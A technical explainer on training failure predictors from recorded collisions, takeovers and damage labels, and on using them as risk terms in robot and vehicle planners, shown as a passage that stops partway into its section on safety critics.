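# Models trained on past failures as safety signals for robots and vehicles

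## What it means to score a planned action by past failures

A failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely an action, or a sequence of actions, is to end in a failure such as a collision or a fall. Engineers train it on recorded data in which each entry has an outcome label showing whether a failure followed. A robot or vehicle choosing between several possible moves can use the model to estimate the risk of each and prefer those with a low predicted risk. Two older safety methods are hand-written rules, such as staying half a metre from any obstacle, and estimates of how uncertain the machine's own predictions are.

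The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions by their results. The state is the complete situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the position and movement of obstacles. No robot has access to the full state, only to observations, which give partial and noisy information about it. In *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation*, Roth, Frey and colleagues (2025) worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose observations include joint positions, recent motion and a height scan of the ground around it. An action is a command to the machine, which for ANYmal consists of forward, sideways and turning velocities. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the situation. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.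 According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), predictions for driving have to reach further ahead than those for a robot arm and have to include other traffic.

Predicting the outcomes of actions can help a planner choose a different action when the acceptable risk changes. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) give the example of a damaged four-legged robot that can climb some stairs, take a mixed path or make a long detour. A trained policy scores the mixed path at 0.62, well above the others, but this score measures confidence in the choice, not the robot's chance of arriving. A model of outcomes gives the stairs a feasibility score of 0.41, the mixed path 0.84 and the detour 0.97. If the operator then asks for less risk, a planner with only the policy's scores can require more confidence and, if no route has enough, stop and ask for help. A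 planner with the outcome scores can switch from the mixed path to the detour. In Iqbal and Kumar's simulations, with a 5% limit on selecting routes that the robot could not reliably complete, outcome models cut the share of declined missions from about 32% to 7–8% on a four-legged robot and from 57% to 35–36% on a humanoid. They concede that a policy given the risk limit as an input might learn to make the same switch.

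### The planning loop

Model predictive control is a common way of turning a world model into behaviour. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, used a plain version of it to make simulated legged bodies follow set paths. At every time step the planner goes through the same routine:

1. It generates a number of candidate plans at random, each a sequence of future actions of fixed length (the horizon).
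2. It runs every plan through the world model, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next one, until it has a predicted path.
3. It computes a cost for each path.
4. It executes the first action of the cheapest plan and throws the rest of that plan away.
5. It takes a new observation and begins again.

The planner discards most of each plan, even a good one, because a world model's errors accumulate. A prediction that is a few centimetres off at the first step becomes the starting point for the second, and by the tenth the predicted robot may be on the wrong side of a doorway. A fresh observation resets the error, and Nagabandi and colleagues note that the scheme compensates well for faults in the model. It helps less where a single action commits the machine, as when a car pulls out into a junction.

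Planners differ mainly in how they generate candidates. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses uniform random sampling because the results of such a simple planner depend almost entirely on the accuracy of the world model. Roth and colleagues' planner creates variants of its previous solution by adding noise, then averages them, giving the better ones more weight. The robot-arm planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) samples plans, fits a new distribution to the best of them and samples again.

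The planner ranks plans only by their cost. In *V-JEPA 2* the cost is the difference between the predicted scene at the end of the plan and a picture of the goal, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) also searches for the plan that ends closest to a goal image. Neither cost has a term for danger, so a plan in which the arm grazes an obstacle scores as well as one in which it passes clear, as long as both end in the same scene.

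The remedy is to add such a term. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compares 50 candidate plans of ten steps each by a cost that, apart from a small charge for large actions, is

C(τ) = d(τ) + λ · R(τ)

where τ is the predicted path, d(τ) the distance between its end and the goal, R(τ) the risk term, and λ a weight that engineers set. A higher λ buys more caution at the price of progress. Because the cost is separate from the world model, engineers can add or replace R without training the world model again.

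### Three sources for the risk term

R can come from a hand-built safety margin, a rule engineers write to define when a state or action is too dangerous. The simplest uses minimum distance, the smallest predicted gap between the machine and any obstacle along the plan. On a robot with lidar, a laser range sensor, this is the shortest reading on any beam at any step. The planner takes its negative, so a closer pass is scored as riskier. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until contact, or until the gap shrinks below a set distance, if the predicted motion continues. Wang's version counts the steps until any lidar reading drops below 0.4 m.

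Distance and TTC can rank danger in opposite orders. A car following ten metres behind another at the same speed won't hit it if both hold their speed, but a car doing 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a stopped lorry, will hit it in three seconds unless it brakes or steers away.

Dynamics uncertainty, a second candidate for R, measures how uncertain the world model's prediction of the next state is. Engineers often estimate it by training several world models on the same data and measuring how far their predictions diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) built uncertainty into planning to avoid overfitting when data were scarce, rather than to detect danger. Uncertainty can be low when a robot is in danger, such as when it rolls straight at a wall, and high when it is safe, such as when it crosses loose gravel in an empty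 yard. In Wang's simulation, penalizing this kind of uncertainty raised the collision rate.

A failure predictor serves the same purpose with an estimate learned from outcome labels. Roth and colleagues trained one network to predict both the robot's future positions and a failure risk between 0 and 1, and their planner weighs the error in reaching the goal against that risk. Learned and hand-built quantities can overlap. *CoFreeVLA* (2026), for two-armed robots, trains its risk estimator on three labels: whether a collision occurs within the horizon, the minimum distance, and the time to the first collision.

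Some predictors return one probability of failure for a whole plan, while others return one per step, which the planner has to combine. Wang adds them. Ten steps at 0.02 each sum to 0.20, close to the 0.18 you get by multiplying the ten chances of survival and subtracting the product from one. Ten steps at 0.3 sum to 3, which is no longer a probability, but the plan still ranks near the bottom.

### Ranking, calibration and the weight λ

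Engineers commonly judge a risk score by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank non-failures as riskier than failures. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, reports AUCs between 0.301 and 0.673 for collision signals drawn from the agents' own outputs. Reversing the signal with the lowest AUC would raise its value to 0.699, but the direction of the association varied between agents and between signals, so any correction would have to be specific to each agent.

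A predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the plans it gives a 10% chance of failure should fail. AUC depends only on how the predictor ranks the plans, so halving every prediction would leave AUC unchanged but make a calibrated predictor's estimates too low.

A hypothetical example illustrates how each property helps a planner. A delivery robot in a corridor meets a moving trolley. It could squeeze past the trolley (plan A), slow down and keep to the wall (plan B), or back off and go round (plan C).

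| Candidate plan | Distance left to goal | Predicted collision probability | Cost at λ = 0 | Cost at λ = 5 | Cost at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 0.30 | **1.0** | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 1.6 m | 0.10 | 1.6 | **2.1** | 3.6 |
| C | 2.8 m | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.9 | **3.2** |

With λ at zero, the robot squeezes past the trolley. Plan B scores best once λ passes 3, and plan C once it passes 15. If the robot can also choose a fourth plan, standing still 4.0 m from the goal at no risk, any λ above 60 makes the penalty heavy enough that it does not move.

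With the weight λ set to 5, a collision that is certain to happen counts as much as five metres of lost progress, and each percentage point of collision risk counts as much as five centimetres. Whether this weight is sensible depends on what the robot might hit, and data on past collisions cannot settle that. No single weight suits every job. Iqbal and Kumar also trained policies with fixed penalties for infeasible routes, and the penalty that worked best changed with the risk limit.

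If the three probabilities are halved, their ranking by danger stays the same, but at λ = 5 plan A now has the lower score (1.75 against 1.85), so the robot chooses it and drives through the gap. A high AUC would not reveal this error, because AUC depends only on the ranking. Engineers can correct a uniform error like this by doubling λ, but no single λ can correct an error that varies with the situation, as when a predictor is accurate near walls but halves the risk near moving trolleys.

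### Where "outcome-supervised" comes from

Wang calls the failure predictor in *Learning from World Feedback* an "outcome-supervised feedback model". "Outcome-supervised" is a term from research on language models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out solutions to school arithmetic problems and trained other models, called reward models, to score them. For the outcome-supervised reward models, they labeled every step in a solution by whether the final answer was right, an idea they credit to Cobbe and colleagues (2021). For the process-supervised ones, human annotators looked for the first major mistake, and the steps from there on counted as incorrect.

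A program can easily check a final answer, whereas the annotators' labels covered only 1,560 solutions. Training on final-answer labels gave nearly the same final-answer accuracy. When the reward model picked among sampled solutions from the same fine-tuned language model, the error rate was 14.8% with outcome supervision and 14.1% with process supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a much clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process-supervised model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model. The two models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better when Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions.

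Outcome supervision has a weakness that also applies to robots and vehicles. It labels a solution correct if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is faulty. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anything leaves a record marked "no collision". When there is a crash, the label doesn't show which of the preceding actions was to blame.

An outcome-supervised model's score for an unfinished solution estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) uses these estimates to choose among unfinished solutions. A planner needs the same kind of estimate for a candidate plan, but for the chance of failure instead of success.

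Wang's classifier fits the name only loosely. Wang traces the analogy to reward models trained on human feedback, citing work from 2020 and 2022 by Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues, and does not cite Uesato or Lightman. The labels also differ, because Uesato and colleagues label every step of a solution with the final result, while Wang labels a state and action as a collision only if the next step ends in one. A reckless approach a few steps earlier is therefore labeled collision-free, even if the crash was already unavoidable. The classifier alone gives little warning of distant danger, so the planner depends on the world model to predict each plan's course up to the point of contact.

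Roboticists were building such models well before the name came into use. They called them collision predictors, or safety critics if the model estimates future failure under a given policy. *BADGR* (2020) describes a ground robot that takes a camera image and a planned sequence of actions and predicts events such as collisions and bumpy terrain. The user writes a reward that weighs those events against reaching the goal. The robot labels the events itself from its own driving, so it has to be able to hit things and keep driving.

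## Recording failures and turning them into training data

A 17-kilogram ground robot like the one in *BADGR* is light enough to gather training data from its own collisions, as long as it has a sensor that registers them. Crashing a car in traffic is too dangerous, so engineers look for a substitute, such as the moments when a safety driver took the wheel. The failure predictor then learns to predict whatever events they labeled as failures.

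### Detecting a failure

Contact is the most direct evidence of failure. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a hobby drone in random straight lines until it hit something, then found the moment of impact in its accelerometer readings. The off-road robot in *BADGR* used an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A sudden drop in both meant that an obstacle had stopped it. A contact label records a real event, but light contact, such as a robot brushing someone's sleeve, may not show in the readings.

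In town, the same robot recorded a collision whenever its lidar measured an obstacle within a set distance, even if the robot had touched nothing. Its builders used this threshold because they did not want the robot to damage property. The label was useless off-road, where the lidar detector counted grass as an obstacle and could record a string of collisions in a meadow while the inertial detector recorded none.

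A predictor trained on proximity labels learns to imitate a hand-built safety margin. If engineers set the threshold at half a metre, passing a wall at 40 centimetres counts as a failure however slowly the robot moves, and hitting a kerb below the lidar's beam does not. More data will not fix this, since every new label comes from the same rule. Such a predictor can still be useful. The model in *BADGR* works from camera images, so it can apply a lidar margin without a lidar, and to actions the robot has not yet taken. But comparing such a predictor with a minimum-distance rule mostly means comparing the rule with an imitation of itself. Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021) likewise acknowledge in *Collision Replay* that if their method used a proximity sensor that triggers at, say, 10 centimetres, the model would learn the distance to a near-collision.

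A human takeover can also serve as a label, without any collision. *LaND* (2020) describes a sidewalk robot with a human monitor who switches off its autonomy whenever it makes an undesirable move. A neural network trained on these interventions, called disengagements, learns which actions tend to lead to them, and the planner avoids those actions. On real sidewalks with parked bicycles, foliage and sun glare, this method worked better than imitation learning and the other reinforcement learning methods in the comparison.

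People can also label failures afterwards by watching recordings. For *FPV-CRASH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 526 crash clips filmed by drones' own cameras. In each clip, they marked the frame of the main impact, after which the drone did not recover control. A second annotator also marked 53 of the clips, and the two marks were within half a second of each other in 85.7% of them and within one second in 95.2%. A drone flying at ten metres per second covers five metres in half a second, so these timestamps are good enough for labels that cover several seconds but poor for labels that cover a single step. Zhang and colleagues left out videos that go black or freeze without a credible sign of contact, and they concede that their dataset may contain too few impacts that happen in the dark or out of view.

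Simulators give the cleanest labels because the program has access to every position and contact force. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) simulated a gripper pulling a red block out from among others and counted a failure whenever any block tilted by 15 degrees or more. They had no such readout on a physical surgical robot, so they trained a neural network to detect collisions from the arm's joint position and sensor readings. The safety critic therefore learned from that network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

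### One episode, three sets of labels

After a detector flags the moment of a failure, engineers have to decide how many of the preceding steps belong to the failure. For a hypothetical delivery robot with half-second steps, the last five seconds before a crash contain ten steps.

| Step | What the robot does | Last step only | Window of four steps | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Drives down the middle of a corridor | safe | safe | failure |
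| 5–6 | Speeds up towards a gap that is too narrow | safe | safe | failure |
| 7 | Could still stop by braking hard | safe | failure | failure |
| 8–9 | Can no longer stop | safe | failure | failure |
| 10 | Hits a trolley | failure | failure | failure |

With last-step labels, the predictor learns to recognize the instant before contact, when an obstacle is directly ahead and very close and the robot is still moving. These labels mark steps 8 and 9 as safe, although the crash is already certain by then. Wang's classifier uses labels of this kind. A safety critic also starts from last-step labels, but its training passes the risk back from each step to the one before, reducing it slightly each time.

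A model trained on window labels predicts the chance of a failure within the next two seconds, which is more useful to a robot without a good world model. The window in the table still misses the actual mistake, the decision at step 5 to speed up. A six-step window would include it, but longer windows also include more steps at which nothing was wrong yet. The right length depends on speed, since in two seconds a slow robot travels two metres and a car in town travels thirty.

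Gandhi and colleagues avoided having to choose the exact point at which a flight became unsafe. They labeled the first part of each flight as safe to continue and the last part as unsafe, then discarded the images in between. This gave their network clear examples to train on, but none from the middle distances, where a drone still has room to turn and has to decide whether to.

Whole-episode labels take the least work to produce, because nobody has to find the moment of failure, but they are also the most misleading about any single step. In the table, they mark driving down the middle of a corridor as a failure. Only other episodes in which the robot drove down the same corridor and reached its goal can correct this. Outcome supervision of language models has the same weakness.

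Raistrick and colleagues labelled each step with the number of steps left until the collision, instead of a yes or no. Step 10 in the table would get 0, step 9 would get 1 and step 1 would get 9. Engineers can turn these counts into labels for a window of any length up to a maximum, which Raistrick and colleagues set at ten steps. The counts depend on how the robot drives as well as on where the obstacles are. In one of their calculations, a robot starts 20 cells from a wall and at each step moves towards it with a probability of 80%, otherwise away from it. On average it needs 33 steps to hit the wall. At 90% it needs 25, and at 45% about 199. A model trained to predict the average would overestimate the distance by an amount that depends on the driving style in the data. Raistrick and colleagues had their model predict the whole spread of counts instead, and took the shortest plausible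 one as the distance. Window labels also depend on driving style, so a predictor that ignores the planned actions and learns from a cautious driver's record will underrate the risk of a reckless plan in the same corridor.

### Feedback on stretches of behaviour

Judging every step of a recorded run takes a lot of work, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses coarser labels. A human evaluator sees the whole run, divided into segments of equal length, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The method aims to learn from these labels which individual states and actions are unsafe.

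If p(sₜ, aₜ) is the model's estimate that the state and action at time t are safe, the chance that a whole segment from time i to time j is safe is the product

p(segment) = p(sᵢ, aᵢ) × … × p(sⱼ, aⱼ)

Chirra and colleagues copy each segment's label to all of its steps and train an ordinary classifier on the steps, accepting that many of the labels are wrong. They do this because fitting p so that these products match the evaluator's answers becomes unstable for long segments, where the product shrinks towards zero. Even if every step is 99% likely to be safe, the product over 500 steps is below 1%.

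The errors only make harmless states look unsafe. A consistent evaluator labels every segment that contains an unsafe state as unsafe, so an unsafe state never receives a "safe" label. A harmless state can appear in both safe and unsafe segments, and the best possible classifier gives it a score equal to the share of its appearances that are in safe segments. Suppose a corridor entrance appears 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones, because the unsafe states usually come a few steps later. Its score is 0.4, which is below one half, so the learned cost function treats the entrance as dangerous.

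Chirra and colleagues show that the cost learned from the evaluator's feedback is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps within the limit on learned cost also keeps within the limit on true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback includes every state and that the evaluator misses nothing unsafe, but people do miss things. Overestimating the cost can also keep a robot out of a safe corridor. More data or shorter segments should reduce the error, but only one-step segments are certain to remove it, and those require the evaluator to judge every step. To save the evaluator's time, they present only runs that contain enough states not yet in the feedback, so the number of requests falls as training goes on. On simulated benchmarks and driving scenarios, their policies performed nearly as well as those trained with the true cost function.

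*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) also tested whole-episode and window labels on the same data. It trained robot arms to imitate human demonstrations in a simulator that measures damage, and used damage labels to decide which demonstrations to imitate rather than to train a failure predictor. One version dropped every episode in which any object was noticeably damaged. Another dropped only the steps that had too much damage in the eight steps after them, which keeps more data but misses mistakes that cause damage later. Both made the arms considerably safer across five household tasks and had little effect on how often they finished. Without any filter, the arm wiped the countertop successfully every time but avoided damage in only 35% of runs.

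### Failures missing from the record

A takeover stops an episode before anyone can see how it would have ended. Statisticians call such data censored. The censoring is especially problematic here because it happens at the most dangerous moments.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 tight passes with a monitor that can take over. Without the monitor, it would hit something in 100 of them. The monitor prevents 90 of these collisions, is too late for ten, and also takes over on 60 passes that would have gone well. The true risk of an unmonitored pass is 10%, but the risk estimated from the data depends on how engineers treat the 150 takeovers.

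| Treatment of the takeovers | Calculation | Failure rate in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no collision" | 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 10 of 850 | 1.2% |
| Count them as failures | 160 of 1,000 | 16.0% |

Excluding the passes in which the monitor took over hardly helps, because they include most of the dangerous ones. The 1% collision rate is correct if the monitor will always be there. If the company plans to remove the monitor, a predictor trained on that rate underestimates the risk tenfold. An automatic emergency brake that was active during recording hides collisions in the same way.

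Counting takeovers as failures seems better for a machine that will eventually run alone, and it errs on the side of caution. But the predictor then learns the monitor's judgement. *LaND* describes its model as predicting disengagements, not collisions. If the monitor takes over at every puddle, the robot will learn to avoid puddles, and no amount of this data will show whether they were dangerous. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without each takeover, if they trust the simulator to reproduce the machine and the people around it.

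Balaji and colleagues point out that most simulators do not model or measure damage, so a robot that wrenches a cupboard door off its hinges can still be scored as successful if the door ends up open. They gave every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls with excessive force, heat, cold or contact with liquid. They tested GR00T, an NVIDIA model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, without training it further on these tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but in only 4% without damaging something. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, but in only 8% without damage. If only task success were recorded, nearly all of these runs would count as successes, and a predictor trained on them would learn to treat forcing the door as acceptable.

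The damage itself is an estimate. For mechanical damage, the program computes a load ε from the contact forces on each part of an object and subtracts health according to

damage = Λ · max(ε − E, 0)

where E is the load that the part can take and Λ sets how quickly harm builds up beyond it. Users enter both values by hand, low E for a wine glass and high E for a pan. So this label is an engineer's threshold as well, although it is one on force, which is closer to what breaks things than distance is. There is some evidence that it carries over to real objects. Balaji and colleagues moved two policies from the simulator to a physical arm for shelving a cereal box and pouring water, with ten trials of each task. The policy trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, by knocking over fragile items or spilling water on a laptop, and the policy trained on the filtered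 data in 15%.

### Counting failures instead of time steps

Data sets for failure prediction contain less information about failure than their size suggests. An episode that ends in a collision may have several hundred steps but only one failure. Labeling every step in a window before the collision as "failure" turns that one failure into four or twenty examples, but they all show the same crash from slightly different distances.

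The precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of independent failures. The standard error is about a tenth of the rate with 100 failures and about a third with ten, whether the data contain ten thousand steps or ten million. Extra safe steps help a model learn what ordinary driving looks like, but they add very little about what goes wrong. The 720,000 data points in *BADGR* are time steps, so we can't tell from that figure alone how much the robot could learn about collisions.

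Engineers also have to keep the steps of one crash together when they divide the data for training and testing. Otherwise the test data contains near-copies of the training data. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem because crash compilations on YouTube reuse each other's footage. Their model, which finds the moment of impact in a finished video, was off by 0.56 seconds on average when clips from one compilation could appear in both the training and test data. When they held out entire compilations for testing, the error rose to 0.72 seconds.

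Rare failures also make alarms unreliable. Suppose that one step in 10,000 is a failure and that a predictor catches 95% of failures, with false alarms on only 1% of safe steps. Over a million steps:

- 100 steps are failures, and the predictor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 steps are safe, and the predictor flags 1%, or 9,999.
- Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is about one in 106.

If a model makes four decisions per second, the rate at which *BADGR* stores its data, a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every 25 seconds, compared with one failure every 42 minutes. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.01%. AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common failures are.

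This arithmetic depends on how engineers label failures. If they label the 20 steps before each crash as failures, one step in 500 counts as a failure, and with the same two percentages about one alarm in six is real. The machine is no safer, since there are still 100 crashes, but each crash now accounts for up to 20 correct alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the machine uses the score. If a planner compares 50 candidate plans, a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly rules out half a plan on average, and the planner can choose another. A machine that brakes at every alarm would be unusable at that rate. False alarms can still be a problem for the planner because they often come in clusters. For example, a predictor that mistakes tall grass for a wall will reject every plan that crosses a meadow.

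Many training sets contain a much higher share of failures than real operation does. Zhang and colleagues matched their 526 crash clips with 526 normal ones, which is convenient for training but makes crashes as common as ordinary flights in the data. A classifier trained on balanced data needs correcting before its output can be used as a probability. On that data, a predicted 95% chance of failure means odds of 19 to 1. Where only one step in 10,000 is a failure, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. A planner that multiplies the uncorrected 95% by its weight λ will be far too cautious.

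### Sources of recorded failures

Most of the real-world evidence on collecting failures is five to ten years old, and much of the recent work generates failures artificially. The table compares the main recorded and simulated collections.

| Collection | How the failures came about | Size of the record | Failures in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, 2017 | Deliberate drone crashes | 40 flight hours | 11,500 |
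| *BADGR*, 2020 | Random driving | 42 hours, 720,000 steps | not stated |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020, simulated blocks | Staged | 20,000 steps | 363 |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020, surgical robot | Staged | 6,000 steps | 649 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Accidents posted online | 1,052 clips | 526 |

Gandhi and colleagues collected crashes by far the fastest, averaging one every 12.5 seconds of flight. Their drone took off in one of 20 indoor environments, picked a random direction, flew until it hit something, returned to its starting point and set off again. Its protective hull was cheap to replace. They did not have people steer the drone into obstacles, because human intuition would have biased the choice of obstacle. After a first round of these flights, they trained a model and let it fly the drone, so that the new crashes came from the model's own mistakes.

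The result was a network that judges from one camera image whether flying straight on is safe, and compares the left and right parts of the image to choose a turn. In six test areas, it flew between about two and nine times as far before a collision as a drone that steered by estimated depth. In a corridor with glass doors, it flew 27.9 metres on average, against 3.1 for the depth method, which treated the glass as open space. Human pilots who could see only the drone's camera image flew 84 metres there and beat the network in four of the six areas. The training data included two of the six areas, each figure comes from five flights, and the depth estimates came from a network published in 2014, so the lead over depth estimation applies to the technology of that time. The finding about glass has aged better, because the drone had hit windows in training and learned to avoid a kind of obstacle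 that the depth method could not detect.

Random driving, the method in *BADGR*, produces fewer failures per hour but a wider range of ordinary situations. Purely random commands would have made the robot drive mostly straight ahead, so *BADGR* used commands that changed gradually. After a collision, the robot backed up, turned and drove on, and a person had to walk over only when it had flipped or was otherwise stuck. The robot collected 34 hours of data in town and 8 off-road.

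The same robot also provides the clearest example of how a few more failures, collected in the right place, can improve a model. A model trained in one area crashed on every trial in another. The robot's builders let it drive around the new area for three hours, labeled the data automatically and continued the training, after which it reached the goal every time. A model trained only on those three hours still failed in most trials, so the older collisions from elsewhere remained useful. All of the driving took place among stationary obstacles. Pedestrians and other cars react to a robot, so one that drives at random near them will mostly record how people respond to erratic driving.

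Staging failures takes the least effort. Thananjeyan and colleagues placed their simulated robots at random points and steered them into the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random jolts once it was close enough to knock something over. Their dataset for this task had 20,000 steps, including 363 failures. When they tested smaller datasets, the robot performed well with as few as 1,000 steps and clearly worse below that. If the 1,000-step dataset had the same proportion of failures, it contained about 18.

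Eighteen failures is a very small number, and it comes from one simulated task with one way of failing, so there is little reason to expect it to be enough for a robot in a busy kitchen. The experiment gives stronger evidence that training on some failures in advance helps. Results on the block task were much worse without that training, whereas turning off further learning during the task did much less harm. Staged failures are limited, though, to the ones engineers thought of.

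Work from 2025 and 2026 on robot arms tries to avoid the labor by creating failures from existing recordings. *Guardian* (2025) automatically generates faulty versions of successful demonstrations, both simulated and real. Simulation allows precise control over what goes wrong, while recordings of real robots look like what the deployed system will encounter. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) uses a world model that generates video from a robot's actions. Its method alters the actions, for instance by closing the gripper too late, closing it too weakly, or shifting it sideways, and the world model renders what would have happened. Four automatic checks then discard clips in which the intended failure does not occur or the physics looks wrong. These checks matter because the accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of the world model.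 If it rendered a badly gripped cup as safely held, a failure would appear as a success.

*FailureGen* (2026) starts with real failures instead. It transfers the motion from a recorded failure into a recording of a successful run, and a world model fine-tuned on both kinds of recording generates the resulting video. In a preliminary test, a detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failure intervals, compared with 28 for a detector trained on real videos alone. Its average precision, which rises as more of its alarms are correct, was 0.51 instead of 0.41. The difference in detections is only five intervals, and recognizing a failure in a video is a different task from predicting whether a plan will fail before the robot carries it out. Because the method reuses motions from recorded failures, it can show a known mistake in many new settings, but its data will not include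 mistakes that no robot has made yet.

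## Predicting failure from a planned sequence of actions

Labelled records show what followed a machine's past actions, but a planner needs to estimate the danger of planned ones. That danger usually depends on the actions that follow. For example, turning towards a wall is harmless if the robot turns back in time. Failure predictors differ mainly in how they account for these later actions.

| Predictor | Input | Output | Source of the later actions |
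|---|---|---|---|
| One-step classifier | One state and one action | Chance of failure at the next step | The plan, which a world model plays out step by step |
| Sequence predictor | The current observation and a whole plan | Chance of failure at each step of the plan | The plan itself |
| Safety critic | One state and one action | Discounted chance of failure from then on | A policy that engineers assume will act afterwards |

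### One-step classifiers

A one-step classifier takes a state s and an action a and returns p, the estimated probability that the next step ends in failure. Engineers train it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. For an example with label y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

For a step that ended in a collision, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 if the predicted collision probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so the loss penalises confident misses heavily. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed collision frequency. If five of 100 nearly identical passes ended in a collision, the average loss is 0.20 for a prediction of 0.05, 0.24 for 0.01 and 0.29 for 0.2. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes the classifier towards calibrated probabilities, as long as failures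 are as common in the training data as in operation.

To score a plan of H steps, the planner applies the classifier to each state that the world model predicts and adds up the results:

R(τ) = p(s₀, a₀) + p(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + p(ŝ_H₋₁, a_H₋₁)

The hat marks a predicted state. Every recorded step is a training example for Wang's classifier, which engineers don't need to retrain when they lengthen the plan.

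The weakness is that the classifier was trained on recorded states but now receives predicted ones. As the world model's errors build up, the classifier may correctly classify a state that the robot will never reach. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, found a similar problem with a simulated four-legged robot. One of their predictors took only states as input, so it needed a simulator to supply the next state, and that simulator omitted some disturbances. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted safety at one point fell to about 0.5, although the state the robot actually reached scored close to 1. The safety system then corrected actions unnecessarily. A version that also took the action as a direct input performed better with pushes and uneven ground, but worse when the robot's actions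 were very noisy.

Adding up probabilities also adds up small errors. If a classifier returns 0.01 for every harmless step, these errors add 0.1 to the total for a ten-step plan and 0.5 to the total for a fifty-step plan. They do not change the ranking if all candidate plans are equally long and the error is the same everywhere. If the error is larger on one type of floor, the planner will avoid that floor for no reason.

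### Sequence predictors

The network in *BADGR* needs no separate world model. It turns a camera image and a plan into predictions in four stages:

1. Convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and further layers reduce the image to a list of numbers.
2. These numbers become the starting memory of an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates its memory after each.
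3. The planned actions, each a forward speed and a turning rate, go into the LSTM one by one.
4. After each action, more layers turn the memory into predictions for that step: the probability of a collision, the probability of bumpy ground and the robot's position.

The collision probability for the third step depends on the image and the first three actions. The network doesn't have to predict future camera images, so its memory only needs to hold information that helps predict the labelled events. The loss sums over all steps and events, using cross-entropy for yes-or-no events such as collisions and squared error for measured quantities such as position.

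Users can change the penalty for each event without retraining the network. When the planner in *BADGR* penalised bumpy ground on an urban course, the average bumpiness was 8.7, compared with 15.0 without that penalty. The robot reached its goal in all 25 runs either way.

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors*, point out that a model that predicts distant events from a single action implicitly depends on the policy that chose the remaining actions in the data, so a cautious driver's record can make a reckless plan look safe. A model that takes the whole planned sequence as input avoids this problem because it can distinguish driving forward and then turning from driving forward and continuing. Engineers can therefore combine data from random driving, old software versions and human drivers, as long as the data includes the dangerous sequences.

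Kahn and colleagues tested the sequence predictor in simulation against two versions of Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of a single action. All the systems practised on a circular path through a forest and then had to follow winding paths that were not in the training data. The sequence predictor succeeded in 75% of attempts, while the Q-learning versions succeeded in 0% and 8.3%. In a simulated city, the car avoided crashing in 73% of attempts with the sequence predictor and in 7% and 0% with the Q-learning versions. The sequence input may not explain the whole gap, because the Q-learning systems date from 2018 and had to learn the task as well as the danger.

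Even when a network is given the full sequence of actions, what the driver knew can still bias its predictions. For example, a person may drive fast through a hanging curtain only when they know that nobody is behind it. If the camera image doesn't show this, the network learns that driving fast through curtains is safe. Random driving, as in *BADGR*, avoids this problem because the actions don't depend on what the driver knows.

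A harder limitation is that the predictor only assesses risk up to the end of the plan. If a plan ends with the robot moving at full speed one metre from a wall, an accurate predictor gives it a low risk because the plan itself contains no collision. Engineers can lengthen the horizon, but they then have to train the network on longer sequences, and the image provides less information about the places the robot will reach later in the plan.

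### Safety critics

A safety critic takes one state and one action, like a one-step classifier, but has no fixed horizon. Thananjeyan and colleagues adopted it from Srinivasan and colleagues, who trained such a critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). It satisfies the equation

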